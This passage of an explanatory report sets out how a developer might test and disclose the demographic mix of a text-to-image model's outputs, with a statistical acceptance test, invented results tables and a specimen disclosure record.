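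Ethnicity is harder to classify than sex. Raza and colleagues measured agreement between annotators at 0.82 for sex and 0.74 for race, where 1 is perfect, and left Latino and Middle Eastern people out of the totals because there were so few. Shen and colleagues merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino faces into one category because their classifiers struggled to separate them, so a model could replace every Latino face with a white one and keep the same score.

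Software errors can also change whether a model passes. Suppose viewers would see 40% of the people in a set of pictures as women, but a program labels 10% of those women as men and 2% of the men as women. The program will report 37.2% women (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.02). People who don't know the target should therefore label a random sample of the pictures so that the developer can correct the program's count. People can also judge more than categories. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which adjusts the demographic mix within pictures of two to four people, asked people which picture in each pair looked more diverse.

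### An acceptance test for a 40% target

The developer should fix the rules before generating anything. Suppose it will tolerate a true share between 35% and 45%, and asks for the whole 95% interval to lie inside that range. With 100 pictures this is impossible, because sampling error alone is almost 10 points either way. With 1,600 pictures it is about 2.4 points, and the model passes if it draws between 598 and 681 women. A model with a true share of exactly 40% will pass about 97% of the time, and one with a true share of 35% only about one time in 40. (The labelling errors in the example above would give an on-target model about 595 women, just too few, which is why the count needs correcting.)

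The 1,600 pictures come from eight wordings of the request, such as "a portrait of" and "a corporate photo of" the worker, with 50 sets of four pictures for each wording. Testers can use the same pictures to check whether the target holds for different wordings and for individual users. The historical check uses 60 prompts for which records establish who was present, with five pictures each.

The check on sex and ethnicity together needs its own target. Suppose four ethnic groups should make up 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the pictures, and women should make up 40% of each group. A model could meet the separate targets for sex and ethnicity while showing women only in the largest group. Matching the combined target would then mean replacing 32 of every 100 pictures.

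Here are the rules and a set of invented results.

| Check | Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share | 598 to 681 women in 1,600 portraits | 632 (39.5%) | Pass |
| Each wording | 30% to 50% women in 200 portraits | 33% to 46% | Pass |
| Sets of four | At most 20% of 400 sets show only men | 61 sets (15%) | Pass |
| Groups of ten | At least two women in 90% of 200 pictures | 188 pictures (94%) | Pass |
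| Historical prompts | At least 95% of 300 pictures match the record | 279 pictures (93%) | Fail |
| Sex and ethnicity | 30% to 50% women in each ethnic group | 42%, 38%, 36% and 23% | Fail |

The developer should not release this model, even though its overall share is almost exactly right. The tuning has unintentionally changed outputs for requests about history, and women from the smallest group appear too rarely. For comparison, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its image generator matched expectations 97% of the time in a similar historical test, up from 92% for DALL·E 3.

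The result for the smallest group is the least precise because it is based on 18 women in 80 pictures. Measuring that group's share to within 5 points would take about 7,400 pictures in total. Other methods can judge many combinations at once. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) presents one such measure, which can also serve as a training objective.

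Side effects are also worth checking. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a model trained to draw a wider range of races, then tests whether it adds people to pictures of landscapes, food or empty rooms. People appeared in 1.6% of those pictures, compared with 2.2% before training.

After fixing the faults, the developer has to repeat every check with new pictures. Rerunning the test on the same model until it passes could approve a faulty model by chance. A model with a true share of 35%, for example, would have about a 40% chance of passing the first check at least once in 20 attempts.

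### The disclosure record

OpenAI has published less about demographic mix since 2025. In its addendum for GPT-4o, it gave the shares of men, women and racial groups but said the data didn't imply a single correct balance. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report how well the company's safeguards block harmful pictures, but give no figures or target for sex or ethnicity.

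A useful record can fit on one page. It should be easy to find from the product, since a disclosure in small print would not be enough under the FTC's proposal. The invented example below is for the hypothetical occupation, after the developer has retrained the model and repeated the test.

| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Kind of request | Generic example: a picture of one or more workers in the occupation, with no sex, date or named person in the prompt |
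| Reference class | People employed in the occupation in the country where the product is sold, of whom 30% are women |
| Source and date | National labour force survey, 2025 averages, published January 2026 |
| Target | 40% women, within 5 points, overall and in each ethnic group within 10 points. This is a prescribed target, 10 points above the real share |
| Reason | At the real share, 24% of users who request four portraits would see only men. At 40%, about 13% would |
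| Approved by | Head of image products, on the advice of a user panel, 1 December 2026 |
| Test result | 651 women in 1,600 portraits (40.7%, with a 95% interval of 38.3% to 43.1%). Women were 34% to 43% of each ethnic group. 291 of 300 historical pictures matched the record. Software labelled the pictures, and two people checked a random 300 |
| Review date | 31 January 2027, or the next model release if that comes sooner |
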